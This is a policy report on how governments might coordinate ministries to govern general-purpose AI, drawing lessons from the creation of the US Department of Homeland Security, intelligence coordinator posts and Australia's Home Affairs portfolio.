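# Cross-departmental institutions for governing general-purpose AI: lessons from the reorganisation of security agencies after major crises

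## Why does general-purpose AI fall between ministries?

General-purpose AI can do many different tasks, such as writing software, analysing biological data and operating other computer programs. Several ministries therefore have a good claim to govern part of it, but none has a good claim to govern all of it. It is fairly obvious which ministry should govern aircraft or medicines, because each has one main use. Governments have faced this difficulty before, most famously with terrorism, and have often responded by creating cross-departmental bodies, whose job is to make several ministries or agencies act on a common plan.

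Article 3(63) of the EU's AI Act, quoted in European Commission guidance, defines a general-purpose model as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can go into many different downstream products. The last property causes much of the administrative trouble, because a bank's customer service, a hospital's record-keeping and a criminal's hacking tool may all run on the same model. *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* (Wallsten, 2026) calls the technology "omni-use", rather than the older "dual-use" (civilian and military). A user can move from medical research to weapons design by typing a different request. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as disruption of the labour market.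 These three categories span the work of police forces, product-safety offices and employment ministries.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Because the category changes as the technology improves, any government that wants to set rules for these models needs a test to identify them, and the choice of test depends on what the government is worried about. The United States currently uses a classified benchmark of hacking ability to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models". A model that was excellent at biology but poor at hacking would fall outside that category.

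### One capability, many ministries

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws. According to S&P Global (2026), the company said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

Finance officials reacted quickly. On 7 April, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called the heads of some of the largest American banks to an urgent closed meeting, described in the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell's *Treasury Secretary and Federal Reserve Chair Warn Bank CEOs About Cybersecurity Risks* (2026). The following week, the model dominated the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* (2026) reports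 that most policymakers had expected to spend that week on the conflict in the Middle East. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England and chair of the Financial Stability Board, said at the meetings that regulators would have to evaluate the threat rapidly.

But banks use the same operating systems and browsers as everyone else, so other ministries care too, for different reasons. An interior ministry has to get civilian networks patched before criminals reach them. A defence ministry protects military networks, but its intelligence agency may also want to exploit flaws in other countries' systems, and so may prefer to keep some flaws secret. A health ministry is responsible for hospitals that run old software with few technicians. Trade officials want the developer to sell abroad, perhaps with some exceptions. A consumer regulator sees the same flaw as a defect in a phone or router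 sold to the public. These views are all reasonable, and each official sees the part of the problem that their office has the staff, data and legal powers to handle.

President Trump responded with an order that divides the work among many agencies. Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, was published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It puts the Treasury in charge of forming a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense), decides which models count as covered frontier models. Homeland Security, through its cybersecurity agency, issues binding directives on the defence of civilian government systems. The White House budget office looks for grant money,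 the personnel office expands the hiring of security specialists, and the Attorney General prosecutes people who use AI to break into computers. Commerce, which includes the government's civilian standards institute, is named only as an office that others must consult. The order says rural hospitals and community banks should get better tools, but it assigns no task by name to the health department or to the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer regulator.

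The choice of lead office also affects how the government defines the problem. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) observed that review under the Secretary of War, rather than a civilian body such as Commerce, frames frontier models as a matter of national security and cyber defence. It expected the process to run as a classified intelligence function, without public rulemaking.

Software flaws are only one part of the problem. In an earlier essay for the magazine *Noema*, Mulgan and Siddarth listed eight kinds of harm from AI, eight domains where harm can occur and eight types of government response. These make 512 combinations, each of which might need its own treatment. They complained that most commentators reduce the subject to one familiar issue, such as copyright, privacy or policing.

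### Gulick's four bases of organisation

The theory of administration suggests that some problems would fall between ministries wherever governments drew the boundaries. Badly placed boundaries may therefore not fully explain why general-purpose AI falls between them.

The standard account goes back to Luther Gulick, an American scholar of public administration, who wrote in 1937 that an organisation can group its work on four bases:

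- Purpose: everyone who helps to provide a particular service, such as defence or education, sits in one department.
- Process: everyone who uses a particular skill or technology, such as lawyers, engineers or statisticians, sits together.
- Clientele: one department serves one group of people, such as children or veterans, in all their needs.
- Place: one department does the work of a particular area, whether a region at home or a territory abroad.

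National ministries are mostly organised by purpose, as Britain's Machinery of Government Committee recommended in 1918. The committee argued that a department serving one class of people would have to provide every sort of service, and could not provide any one service as well as a specialist department would. In *The Proverbs of Administration* (1946), the political scientist Herbert Simon replied that the committee had offered no proof. He also objected more generally that the four bases for organising departments (purpose, process, clientele and place) compete, so choosing one at any given level of an organisation means giving up the advantages of the other three.

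He illustrated this with two recommendations about schoolchildren's health. In one, a local health department complains that the school board runs the school health programme and asks the board to hand it over. In the other, a school board complains that it has almost no control over its pupils' health and asks to take over that work. Both requests sound reasonable, but whichever succeeds, children's health will be managed separately from either their schooling or everyone else's health.

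Simon also thought that what counts as a single purpose depends partly on language. Fire protection can be one purpose, a part of public safety, or a combination of preventing fires and fighting them. People tend to treat two activities as one job when they have a word that covers both. This is a problem in AI policy, where Wallsten counts at least four meanings of "AI safety": research on making systems pursue the goals their designers intend, tests for dangerous capabilities, engineering for reliability, and the design of governing institutions. A ministry that takes on "AI safety" may therefore do quite different work from what other ministries assume.

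Scholars still disagree about whether Simon's critique of Gulick was fair. Georgiou's *A Blast at the Past* examines the critique in detail and finds much of its argument flawed and misleading. The dispute matters little here, because Simon accepted the four bases as a way to describe and diagnose organisations. He objected to treating them as rules for choosing the right design.

The distinction between grouping officials by expertise and grouping them by subject explains the problem with AI fairly well. A ministry of AI would be a process department, bringing together the people who understand the models but separating them from the people who understand banks, hospitals and warships. Leaving AI to existing ministries keeps the subject experts together but spreads the AI experts thinly.

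### Three ways in which coordination fails

The 1937 volume edited by Gulick and Lyndall Urwick includes the remark, reproduced in Colwell's *The Big List Of Gulick And Urwick Quotes*, that friction between departments is greatest where they overlap. Peters's interviews with senior officials in Canada, Britain and Australia for *Managing Horizontal Government* (1998) give this some support. Several of the Canadians said that the hardest organisations to coordinate were those with similar outlooks and services, because they fought over the same budgets and responsibilities. Peters did not choose a representative sample, so this is better treated as informed testimony than as a measurement.

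Three failures can follow.

No ministry acts, because each assumes that the matter belongs to another or lacks the power to take it up. Peters gives the example of American programmes that pushed people off welfare without any link to programmes for training and child care. With AI, a small hospital's software could go unfixed if the cyber agency and the health ministry each waited for the other to fix it.

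Some government agencies pursue conflicting goals. Parts of the US government urged citizens not to smoke while others supported tobacco farming and promoted tobacco exports. Each policy had its own backers and legal basis, which is why such contradictions can last for years. The same kind of conflict arises when an intelligence agency keeps a software flaw secret while a civilian agency wants everyone to patch it.

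No agency sees the whole problem, so each may do its own job competently without knowing how its decisions affect the others. Peters (2018), in *The challenge of policy coordination*, recalls that the new Department of Homeland Security announced that Americans would need passports to travel to Canada and Mexico, but did not tell the State Department, which then had to issue millions of them. Duplication often has the same cause, as when one agency digs up a street days after another has repaired it. The problem is more serious when warning signs are scattered across agencies. A bank supervisor, a hospital regulator and a military network operator may each notice one odd intrusion, but only someone with all three reports could tell that a single model was behind them.

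Officials usually know about these problems, but Peters lists several reasons they persist: agencies hoard information because it gives them power, they defend their budgets and staff, and their managers answer for targets that cover only their own organisation. A more respectable reason is that auditors and parliaments want to know who spent the money and who made the decision, and joint work makes both harder to trace.

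### From committee to merged department

Les Metcalfe, a scholar of European administration, devised a nine-step scale of government coordination that Peters uses. At the first step, ministers decide independently. Over the next four, they inform each other, consult each other, avoid open disagreement and search for agreement. A central authority arbitrates disputes at the sixth step, limits what ministries may do at the seventh and establishes priorities at the eighth. The ninth step is a single strategy for the whole of government, which Peters's earlier study, in its version of the scale, describes as unlikely to be attainable in practice.

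Institutional forms differ mainly in how far up this scale they can push unwilling ministries. A committee brings ministers or officials together to bargain. A coordinator, whom Americans often call a "czar", is personally responsible for a subject but must align agencies that keep their own heads, staff and legal powers. A joint centre is a standing office where people from several agencies work on their combined information. A lead unit sits inside one ministry and is responsible for a strategy that binds the others. A merged department, the tightest form, puts existing agencies under one head and one budget.

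An independent regulator falls outside this range. It mainly applies law to companies, and legislators usually keep ministers out of its individual decisions. It can exist alongside any of the other forms.

| Form | Who decides | Who pays | Who employs the staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee | Members jointly, usually by consensus | Each ministry, for its own work | Each ministry; the centre may supply a small secretariat |
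| Coordinator | Agency heads; the coordinator advises, convenes and presses | Each agency, from its own budget | The agencies; the coordinator has a small office |
| Joint centre | The centre's head on analysis; the agencies on operations | A central budget, contributions from agencies, or both | Largely the home agencies, which lend people on secondment (a temporary posting) |
| Lead unit | The host minister on strategy; other ministers on their own operations | The host for the unit; each ministry for its share of the work | The host ministry |
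| Merged department | One minister | One departmental budget | The department |
| Independent regulator | Its board or head, within limits set by statute | The legislature, or fees from industry | The regulator |

These are typical arrangements, and real bodies mix them. For instance, a coordinator with a formal say over agency budgets has much more power than one who can only call meetings. A coordinator without such powers relies heavily on the backing of the president or prime minister.

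Moving down the first five rows concentrates more authority in one place, but it does not guarantee that the people there will cooperate. Peters warns that a merger may simply move the coordination problem inside the new department. The US Department of Defense dates from 1947, yet when he wrote in 2018 its four services still had separate cultures and did not always work well together. He also notes that governments often use several coordination devices at once and then have to coordinate those too. No organisation chart can set priorities, and some of the officials he interviewed in the 1990s wanted politicians to do so, instead of leaving the decision to civil servants and then blaming them for it.

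### Why terrorism is the usual comparison

Most of the recent experience with these forms comes from counter-terrorism, where responsibilities were divided mainly by place. Democracies had commonly assigned intelligence work abroad and investigation at home to separate sets of agencies under different laws, partly to protect their own citizens from surveillance. Terrorists could plan in one country, raise money in a second and attack in a third, leaving each agency with only part of the information.

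After the attacks of 11 September 2001, governments reorganised to work across the divide between foreign and domestic security. The United States appointed coordinators, founded a joint centre and merged agencies into a new department, while Britain put one unit in its interior ministry in charge of a strategy that also covered other departments. General-purpose AI crosses the same divide, since people in one country can use a model built in another to attack banks and hospitals in a third.

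## What happened when the United States merged 22 agencies after 9/11?

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) opened in January 2003 and put 22 existing agencies under one secretary. Auditors have followed it closely, which makes it an unusually good case for judging what a merger can do. The merger gave the United States a single force of border inspectors. But after 23 years the department still has no common accounting system, and the FBI and CIA, which held much of the intelligence on terrorism, never joined it.

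### From a White House office to a department

Proposals to reorganise came before the attacks. In December 2000 a commission led by Virginia's governor, James Gilmore, recommended a counter-terrorism office in the White House. Two months later a commission led by former senators Gary Hart and Warren Rudman recommended a new agency instead. According to the Congressional Research Service's *HSA@20 Episode Companion* (2023), a House bill would have built that agency from eight bodies, including the Customs Service, the Border Patrol, the Coast Guard and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which responds to natural disasters.

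President George W. Bush at first chose a coordinator. On 8 October 2001 he set up an Office of Homeland Security in the White House under Tom Ridge, a former governor of Pennsylvania. Three days later Senators Joseph Lieberman and Arlen Specter introduced a bill for a full department. Bush resisted the idea until 6 June 2002, when he proposed a department of his own.

Nine House committees then had less than three weeks to comment on a bill that reorganised much of the government, and the House voted on 26 July. The Senate took until after the November elections, largely because the parties disagreed over the labour rights of the new department's staff. Bush signed the Homeland Security Act on 25 November 2002. The department came into being on 24 January 2003, and most of the agencies transferred on 1 March.

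Many of them did a good deal of work that had little to do with terrorism:

| Agency | Previous home | Work apart from counter-terrorism |
|---|---|---|
| Customs Service | Treasury | Collecting duties and enforcing trade law |
| Immigration and Naturalization Service | Justice | Deciding applications for residence and citizenship |
| Coast Guard | Transportation | Rescue at sea, ship safety, pollution, fisheries |
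| FEMA | Independent | Natural disasters, flood insurance |
| Secret Service | Treasury | Investigating counterfeit money |
| Transportation Security Administration (TSA) | Transportation | Very little; Congress had founded it in November 2001 to secure transport |
| Plum Island Animal Disease Center | Agriculture | Research on livestock diseases |

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, expected the new Department of Homeland Security to have about 170,000 employees and a budget of almost $40 billion. In *Major Management Challenges and Program Risks* (2003), it compared the merger with the creation of the Defense Department half a century earlier. It thought the new merger might be harder because Homeland Security had to combine police officers, biologists, computer specialists and disaster planners, while nearly all the agencies that formed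 the Defense Department already worked mainly on national defence. Homeland Security has since grown to more than 250,000 employees, and Currie (2025), in *Department of Homeland Security*, put its annual discretionary budget at about $60 billion, plus disaster aid.

### How politics shaped the design

Cohen, Cuéllar and Weingast argue in *Crisis Bureaucracy* (2006) that Bush changed his mind and sought such a large department partly to avoid being on the losing side of a major issue, but more for reasons of domestic policy. An administration can move an agency with many duties into a department whose leaders are accountable mainly for preventing terrorism, and give the agency new security work without promising it extra money. The agency then has to take staff and money from its older duties. In this way, a president who dislikes environmental or safety regulation can weaken it without repealing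 any law.

They offer three kinds of evidence. First, the administration pressed for the largest possible department although some of its own aides had warned of the security risks. Second, legislators and agency staff said openly at the time that the agencies' older duties would suffer. Third, the White House promised that the merger would need no new money, even while it considered adding the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Federal Aviation Administration, which made little sense as security policy.

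The evidence is circumstantial, and the three scholars leave open how far Bush and his advisers consciously planned the result. The 2001 House bill had also included the Coast Guard, months before the attacks and without White House involvement, so there was a respectable security argument for moving at least that agency. The promise of no new money is harder to explain on security grounds. *Running Aground* (Cuéllar, 2007) recounts that GAO had warned that the merger needed substantial budget increases to have a chance of success.

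The Coast Guard cut back several of its older duties after the attacks. Before them, it spent 62% of its operating hours on work other than homeland security. Members of both parties feared for that work, and the House committee in charge of the bill voted to keep the agency out of the department, but it was included anyway. In the year to March 2003, its boats and aircraft spent a third fewer hours on protecting marine life, 43% fewer on marine safety, and 64% fewer on environmental protection. Its annual spending on environmental protection fell from over $250 million in 2001 to under $150 million in 2005.

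Nearly all of the fall in hours came before the Coast Guard changed departments, so the attacks must have caused most of it. Cuéllar argues that the merger then made the new priorities permanent. He cites the department's own figures, which show the share of resources for work other than homeland security falling from 40% in 2003 to 10% in 2006 while the overall budget stayed nearly flat. Some of that drop may be relabelling, since agencies had good reason to describe their work as security. Even so, it seems fair to expect a similar shift if a government moved a health or product-safety regulator into an AI department that ministers judged by its work on hacking and weapons.

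Congress and the White House left the FBI and the CIA out of the new department. This was a large omission, because the attacks had exposed poor information-sharing between agencies, and these two held much of the information. GAO listed both among the outside bodies that the department would depend on to succeed. The Heritage Foundation's *The President's Proposal to Create a Department of Homeland Security*, which was generally aimed at making the plan work, concluded that the White House would still need its own coordinator after the merger.

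The division of work between Homeland Security and the FBI still causes problems. In 2023 GAO recommended that the two organisations check whether their formal agreements fully set out how they would work together against domestic terrorism. Currie reported that two years later they had reached one new agreement, to post an FBI employee to a Homeland Security counter-terrorism office. The merger had changed where agencies struggled to coordinate but had not solved the problem, much as one would expect from Peters's work on coordination.

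### FEMA and Hurricane Katrina

Hurricane Katrina struck the Gulf Coast on 29 August 2005, flooded most of New Orleans and killed more than a thousand people. By then FEMA's director reported to the secretary of homeland security rather than directly to the president, as he had before 2003. Michael Brown, the director during the flood, later told senators that the merger had taken money and staff from FEMA, and that he had dealt with the White House directly because going through the secretary would have wasted his time. A House select committee found in *A Failure of Initiative* (2006) that the secretary, Michael Chertoff, had carried out his duties under the national response plan late, ineffectively or not at all. It also criticised the state and the city for ordering the evacuation too late.

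The merger may not explain all of this. Brown had an obvious interest in blaming it, and he had little experience of disasters when he came to FEMA in 2001. The Coast Guard, which was in the same department, is a useful comparison. It rescued nearly half of the 75,000 people stranded in New Orleans, according to a newspaper account that Cuéllar cites. The Homeland Security Act required the secretary to keep the Coast Guard as a distinct body and restricted transfers of its assets and functions, but it gave FEMA no such protection.

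Congress gave FEMA similar protection in 2006, exempting it by law from the secretary's general power to reorganise the department. From 2007, according to the Congressional Research Service, Congress blocked the use of that power across the whole department in almost every year's budget. Secretaries had used it nine times, once for a major reorganisation in 2005 and 2006. Congress had given one official wide authority to integrate the agencies, then largely withdrew it after a disaster.

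Some legislators wanted to take FEMA out of the department. Early in the Obama administration, the department's inspector general advised against this. McNeill agreed in *Restructuring FEMA*, arguing that another reorganisation would be costly. Undoing a merger causes many of the same disruptions as the merger itself.

Disaster recovery also remained fragmented after FEMA moved into the Department of Homeland Security. More than 30 federal entities are involved, with different rules and deadlines and limited data sharing. In 2025 GAO added disaster assistance to its High-Risk List of government operations especially vulnerable to waste, mismanagement or failure.

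### Two decades of audits

GAO had put the merger itself on that list in January 2003, before most of the agencies had moved. It gave three reasons: the task was very large and complex, many of the agencies already had serious management problems, and failure could endanger the country. It also warned that large organisations generally take five to seven years to transform successfully, and that private companies usually become less productive just after a merger. Managers turn their attention from the work to the integration, and employees worry about their jobs. That timescale is longer than ChatGPT has existed, which is a serious objection to using a merger as a quick response to AI.

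Ten years passed before GAO narrowed its concern. HSToday reports that by 2013 GAO had found considerable progress by the department in forming a single organisation. From then on, according to GAO's page *DHS Management*, the listing covered the management of purchasing, information technology, finance and staff. In 2023 GAO narrowed it again, to information technology and finance.

The agencies' finances have been particularly hard to merge. The department tried to build one financial system for all its agencies between 2004 and 2006 and again between 2007 and 2011, and failed both times. In 2014 it gave up and let its agencies modernise their systems separately. The Coast Guard's new system reached full operation only in 2025. FEMA's is still under way at an estimated cost of $853 million, and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports people inside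 the country, had not yet drafted a cost estimate, according to GAO's *Financial Management Systems* (2026). So the department has not fully gained one of the more basic advantages of a merger, a secretary who can see where all the money goes.

The department has also been slow to adopt common language. In 2021 GAO recommended that it agree on what its offices mean by "targeted violence". By February 2025 the definition was still in draft.

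Despite these failures, the department responds to its auditors at least as well as the government as a whole. GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026) reports that it had implemented 86% of the recommendations made five years earlier, compared with 77% across the government. The department has yet to carry out 507 recommendations, but one with so many functions will receive a great many.

Homeland Security's staff rated it poorly for years. In the government's 2006 survey of its employees, the department came last of 36 agencies for job satisfaction. For most of the 2010s it was also last among large agencies in the yearly ranking by the Partnership for Public Service, a non-profit that studies the federal workforce. The jobs themselves may explain this better than the merger does. Airport screeners had low pay and hard conditions, and their low scores pulled the average down, while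 the Coast Guard usually scored much higher.

### Congress did not merge its committees

The executive branch combined the agencies into the Department of Homeland Security, but Congress mostly let its existing committees keep their powers over them. In 2004 the 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry into the attacks, counted 86 committees and subcommittees with some jurisdiction over the department and recommended a single main point of oversight. By 2011 there were more than 100, including the Senate's committee on ageing, according to Roll Call's *Oversight Confusion Hinders Security Policy* (2011).

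The number of congressional bodies overseeing the Department of Homeland Security depends on how they are counted. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2014) found 88 in 2004 and 92 in the Congress that ended in early 2013, plus 27 caucuses, commissions and other groups. The Heritage Foundation's *Politics Over Security* counted 108, compared with 36 for the Defense Department, whose budget was ten times as large. All the counts show little or no consolidation. Good Authority's *There’s just one Department of Homeland Security* (2021) still found more than 90.

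Senior officials at the Department of Homeland Security lose a lot of time to oversight by many congressional committees. In one two-year Congress, the department's staff took part in 289 hearings and 4,300 briefings and other meetings, according to a statement published by the House Rules Committee Democrats (2014). Good Authority cites research finding that Congress has less influence over an agency, relative to the White House, when more committees share the oversight. Shared oversight also leaves gaps. In 2020 the department's intelligence office circulated reports about journalists to law enforcement officers in Portland, Oregon, and Congress did little to examine this.

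Members of Congress have good reasons to keep the current committee structure, because a seat on a committee that oversees part of homeland security brings funding, favour and a voice in debates that voters care about. The Atlantic Council (2020) noted that Congress had not passed a comprehensive law setting the department's powers and programmes since the original 2002 act. A government that merges its AI bodies but leaves its parliament's committees unchanged could well end up in a similar position.

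The merged agencies share an annual budget, so a dispute over immigration can delay funding for all of them. In the department's first years, its budget was among the earliest that Congress passed, but disputes over immigration later made it one of the hardest to pass. The department had no annual budget for 76 days, from 14 February to 30 April 2026, and the gap lasted 116 days for ICE and the Border Patrol, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Lapses in DHS Appropriations* (2026).

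Law enforcement officers generally keep working during a funding lapse, but the department's contingency plan called for its headquarters and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian networks, to stop most activities and send most of their staff home. Money from an earlier law softened the effects for parts of the department. Still, the lapse, which resulted from a dispute over immigration, left CISA without a budget during the April weeks when finance officials held urgent meetings about Claude Mythos Preview.

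### The case for the department

Shared border and screening systems are the merger's clearest gains. Before 2003 a traveller arriving at an American airport could meet immigration, customs and agriculture inspectors from three departments. The new Customs and Border Protection agency combined these inspectors into one force. From January 2004 the department took fingerprints and photographs of many foreign visitors on arrival and compared them with government records. TSA later replaced the airlines in checking passengers against the no-fly list.

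An arrest in May 2010 shows why the merger was worthwhile. Faisal Shahzad, who had left a car bomb in Times Square two days earlier, boarded a flight to Dubai. The airline had not checked the latest version of the no-fly list, but Customs and Border Protection staff found his name on the passenger list just before departure, and officers arrested him on the plane.

But it is very hard to show that the department has prevented attacks. Someone who abandons a plan because of fingerprint checks leaves no record. Large attacks in the United States were also rare before 2001, and the FBI, the intelligence agencies and foreign police forces all expanded their work afterwards. The department also cannot publish everything it knows about failed plots.

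In *Has Homeland Security kept up with its mission?* (Harvard Gazette, September 2026), Alejandro Mayorkas, homeland security secretary under President Biden, said that the country is safer than in 2001. He credited better coordination across the federal government and with states and allies, which is a broader claim than that the merger worked. He thought the department's structure was still effective against terrorism and needed no wholesale change, though he would give CISA new powers and move some counter-terrorism grants out of FEMA. Mayorkas ran the department for four years, so he is likely to defend it, but he also knows its workings better than most of its critics.

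Paul Rosenzweig, a Republican security expert, draws the opposite conclusion from the same rarity of attacks. In AlterNet's *Republican security expert calls for overhaul of Trump's 'rogue agencies'*, he argues that FEMA should become independent again because attacks on American soil are now so infrequent. He would also break up most of the rest of the department.

### Calls to break it up

People across the political spectrum have proposed dismantling the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). On the right, Project 2025's *Mandate for Leadership*, a plan that conservative groups drew up for the next Republican president, argued that the agencies had never become "One DHS". It proposed creating a separate border and immigration department and moving CISA to Transportation, FEMA to Interior or Transportation, and the Coast Guard to Justice or Defense.

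Critics on the left mainly complain that the merger put too much coercive power under one political appointee. In *20 Years Later, It’s Time to Overhaul the Department of Homeland Security*, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) counted more than 62,000 law enforcement officers in the department, by far the most in any federal agency. It noted that the first Trump administration had sent some of them to racial-justice protests in 2020, and argued that smaller agencies with clearer missions would be easier to oversee.

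That complaint grew much stronger in 2026, after immigration agents killed two American citizens during a large deployment in Minnesota. Miles Taylor, the department's chief of staff in Trump's first term, once believed in the merger. He now wants to split off immigration, protect more agency heads from political dismissal and strengthen the inspector general, according to The New Civil Rights Movement's *‘Detonate’ DHS — or Face a Police State* (2026).

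In October Representative Delia Ramirez introduced a bill to abolish the department. According to Common Dreams' *After Raid of Omar’s Home and Latest ICE Shooting, Ramirez Unveils Bill*, it would move TSA and the Coast Guard to Transportation, customs to the Treasury and immigration enforcement to Justice, and create a Department of Community Safety to run FEMA. Markwayne Mullin, the current secretary, had already said that abolition would never happen (Blaze News, *'NEVER going to happen'*, 2026).

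The bill has little chance while Trump can veto it, and Democrats are divided over it. Bennie Thompson will probably chair the House Homeland Security Committee from January 2027. He told Bazail-Eimil and Miller, in *Bennie Thompson has big plans to clean up DHS in 2027*, that he would rather fix ICE than abolish it. He plans closer oversight, including of CISA, which has lost around a third of its staff under the current administration.

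CISA's losses are the most relevant to AI. Ramirez argues, in IBTimes UK's *Proposal to Dismantle DHS Gains Momentum*, that immigration enforcement has taken resources from cyber defence, disaster response and work at sea. The president might have cut CISA wherever it sat, so the cuts cannot be blamed entirely on the department's structure. But *Crisis Bureaucracy* described much the same mechanism twenty years earlier, in which the department favoured counter-terrorism and neglected environmental protection. In a merged department, the leaders' top priority can draw resources from everything else.

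### Australia's looser merger

Australia tried a milder version in 2017. Prime Minister Malcolm Turnbull announced a Home Affairs portfolio in July, and it began work that December. One minister became responsible for immigration, the border force, the federal police, the domestic intelligence agency (ASIO), the criminal intelligence commission and the financial intelligence agency (AUSTRAC). Turnbull compared the portfolio to the British Home Office and called it a federation of agencies rather than an American-style department. The police and intelligence bodies kept their own heads and legal powers.

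He also kept an important check by leaving the power to approve ASIO's warrants with the Attorney-General, so the minister who oversaw the agency's work did not also authorise its surveillance.

In 2022 Anthony Albanese's new Labor government moved the federal police, the criminal intelligence commission and AUSTRAC from Home Affairs to the Attorney-General's portfolio, and ASIO followed in 2024. After Albanese won a second election in May 2025, he returned all four to Home Affairs. An Australian prime minister can make most such changes by administrative order, whereas moving an American agency usually takes an act of Congress because the president's general power to reorganise departments expired in 1984.

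The Australian arrangement is therefore much easier to correct, but also to disrupt. The agencies kept their own staff and powers throughout, so we can learn little from their moves about whether a deeper merger would have improved their work.

### What auditors recommend for mergers

In September 2002, two months before the Homeland Security Act became law, GAO brought together leaders from business and government to discuss what makes mergers succeed. It published nine practices in July 2003:

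- The most senior leaders drive the change themselves.
- The organisation has a coherent mission and strategic goals that fit together.
- Leaders choose a few principles and priorities at the outset.
- They set goals and a timetable, so that staff can see progress from the first day.
- A dedicated team manages the transition.
- Staff appraisals make people responsible for their part in the change.
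- Leaders communicate early and often, and report on progress.
- Employees contribute their own ideas and gain a stake in the result.
- The new organisation builds good systems for staff, technology, purchasing and finance.

This advice is sensible, if fairly general, and it comes from practitioners' experience rather than a controlled comparison of mergers. It was also hard to follow in 2003, because the department had to be running within 60 days of the act. Ron Sanders, who contributed to a 2011 study of the merger, says in *Creation of DHS, intelligence office a ‘cautionary tale’* that this deadline forced the department to assemble its leadership from whoever was available, including many people whom the Senate had already confirmed for other jobs. The study found that leaders of such reorganisations often neglect management, as the founders of Homeland Security did.

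## Can a coordinator lead agencies it does not control?

The FBI and the CIA stayed out of the Department of Homeland Security, so the United States needed another way to make its intelligence agencies work together. Congress created a coordinator post in 2004, although an earlier one, created in 1947, had been disappointing. The record of these two posts and similar ones for drugs and cyber security suggests that agencies comply when a coordinator can affect their budgets or their officials' careers, or clearly speaks for the president. A legal duty to "coordinate" has achieved little by itself.

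### The National Security Act of 1947

After the Second World War, President Truman and many of his aides believed that the armed services could have blunted the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor if they had shared their intelligence. Their remedy, the National Security Act of 1947, created the CIA and the National Security Council, where the president discusses foreign and defence policy with the main cabinet secretaries. As Director of Central Intelligence, the head of the CIA also had to coordinate the intelligence offices of the armed services and the State Department. But the act left those offices independent, an arrangement that *Central Intelligence* (Warner, 2001) calls "coordination without control".

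The director of central intelligence had wider powers before the National Security Act of 1947 than after it. In July 1946 a committee of cabinet secretaries told the director to coordinate all of the government's foreign intelligence work. The Army kept its own collectors anyway, arguing that the order covered only "organized" operations. After the 1947 act, a new directive let the director carry out surveys and inspections and send recommendations to the National Security Council.

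Later presidents kept rewriting these instructions. Nixon gave the director a part in preparing a common intelligence budget, Carter gave him full responsibility for approving it, and Reagan reduced that authority. In 1996 Congress required the secretary of defense to seek the director's agreement before choosing the heads of three large intelligence agencies. If the director refused, the secretary could still recommend a candidate to the president.

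None of this changed who held most of the money. Zelikow (2012) explains in *The Evolution of Intelligence Reform, 2002–2004* that even the CIA's funds came through the defence subcommittees of Congress and the Defense Department ran most of the other programmes. He guesses that at least 85% of the American intelligence effort during the Cold War served defence purposes, though he offers the figure mainly to provoke better estimates.

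A president's displeasure did not always change the system. In January 1961, at the end of eight years in office, Eisenhower told the council that he did not see why four intelligence services should all try to find out where the Soviet Union built its submarines, which he thought was the CIA's job. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had argued that the work needed people who understood nuclear submarines. Bank supervisors and hospital regulators would make much the same argument to an AI coordinator, often correctly.

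### Who wanted a weak coordinator?

*Flawed by Design* (Zegart, 1999) argues that existing departments bargained to keep new agencies weak. Officials in the War, Navy, State and Justice departments had their own intelligence work to protect. They also had more expertise than the politicians and would still be in their jobs after the next election. Members of Congress had little to gain from building an effective foreign policy system. The CIA therefore began without the legal authority to do the job its founders had announced.

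The Army's reading of the word "organized" fits this account well, but the White House also contributed. According to Warner, Truman's aides kept the intelligence provisions as short as possible because they feared that details would endanger their main goal, unifying the armed services.

Zegart's one exception is the National Security Council. It started poorly but grew powerful, with little change in the law, because several presidents wanted a stronger council and used gaps in the act to build up its staff. Truman at first had so little use for the council that he stayed away from its meetings for a year, according to the website War on the Rocks. The council had about 20 professional staff by the early 1960s and about 100 under George W. Bush.

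The American Interest's *Don't Retire the National Security Act* (2017) argues instead that the 1947 system worked tolerably well. It attributes the two biggest disasters of the period, the Vietnam War and the 2003 invasion of Iraq, to leaders' judgement. Bush apparently never held a formal National Security Council meeting on whether to invade Iraq, so a better-designed council might have made no difference. The essay also raises the question of which Cold War failures different organisations would have reversed.

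A loose system also has reasonable arguments in its favour. Warner notes that it leaves the military in control of the intelligence it needs in battle, encourages competing views, and stops the president's chief intelligence adviser from gaining dangerous political power at home.

These arguments are strong against Zegart's harshest conclusion, that the agencies were largely incapable of protecting the country, but they defend the coordinator less well. Vietnam and Iraq were decisions about whether to fight, which no intelligence coordinator would have made. A surprise attack is a fairer test of a coordinator, because separate agencies may each hold a few of the clues, as they did before the attacks of September 2001, when the system did badly.

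### Too many jobs

The 9/11 Commission's *How to Do It?*, a chapter of its 2004 report, found that the Director of Central Intelligence had at least three jobs. He ran the CIA, managed a loose group of 15 agencies and parts of agencies, and briefed the president as the government's chief analyst. No recent director had done all three effectively. The job of managing the group usually suffered, partly because the director had so little power over the other agencies. Directors often did not use even the powers they had.

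The commission thought any chief executive needs the power to control money, hire and fire senior managers, and set common standards for staff and information systems. The director had none of these powers across the agencies. His main budget power outside the CIA was to combine the agencies' requests into one programme, which reached Congress in 15 separate volumes.

The commission proposed a National Intelligence Director who would not run the CIA. The CIA competes with other agencies for money, so a director who also ran it would be both an advocate and the judge. American law and custom also discouraged giving the head of the CIA a clear role in domestic intelligence collection. The commission admitted that a director without a large agency might have a weaker base of support, but judged that separating the two jobs was still worthwhile.

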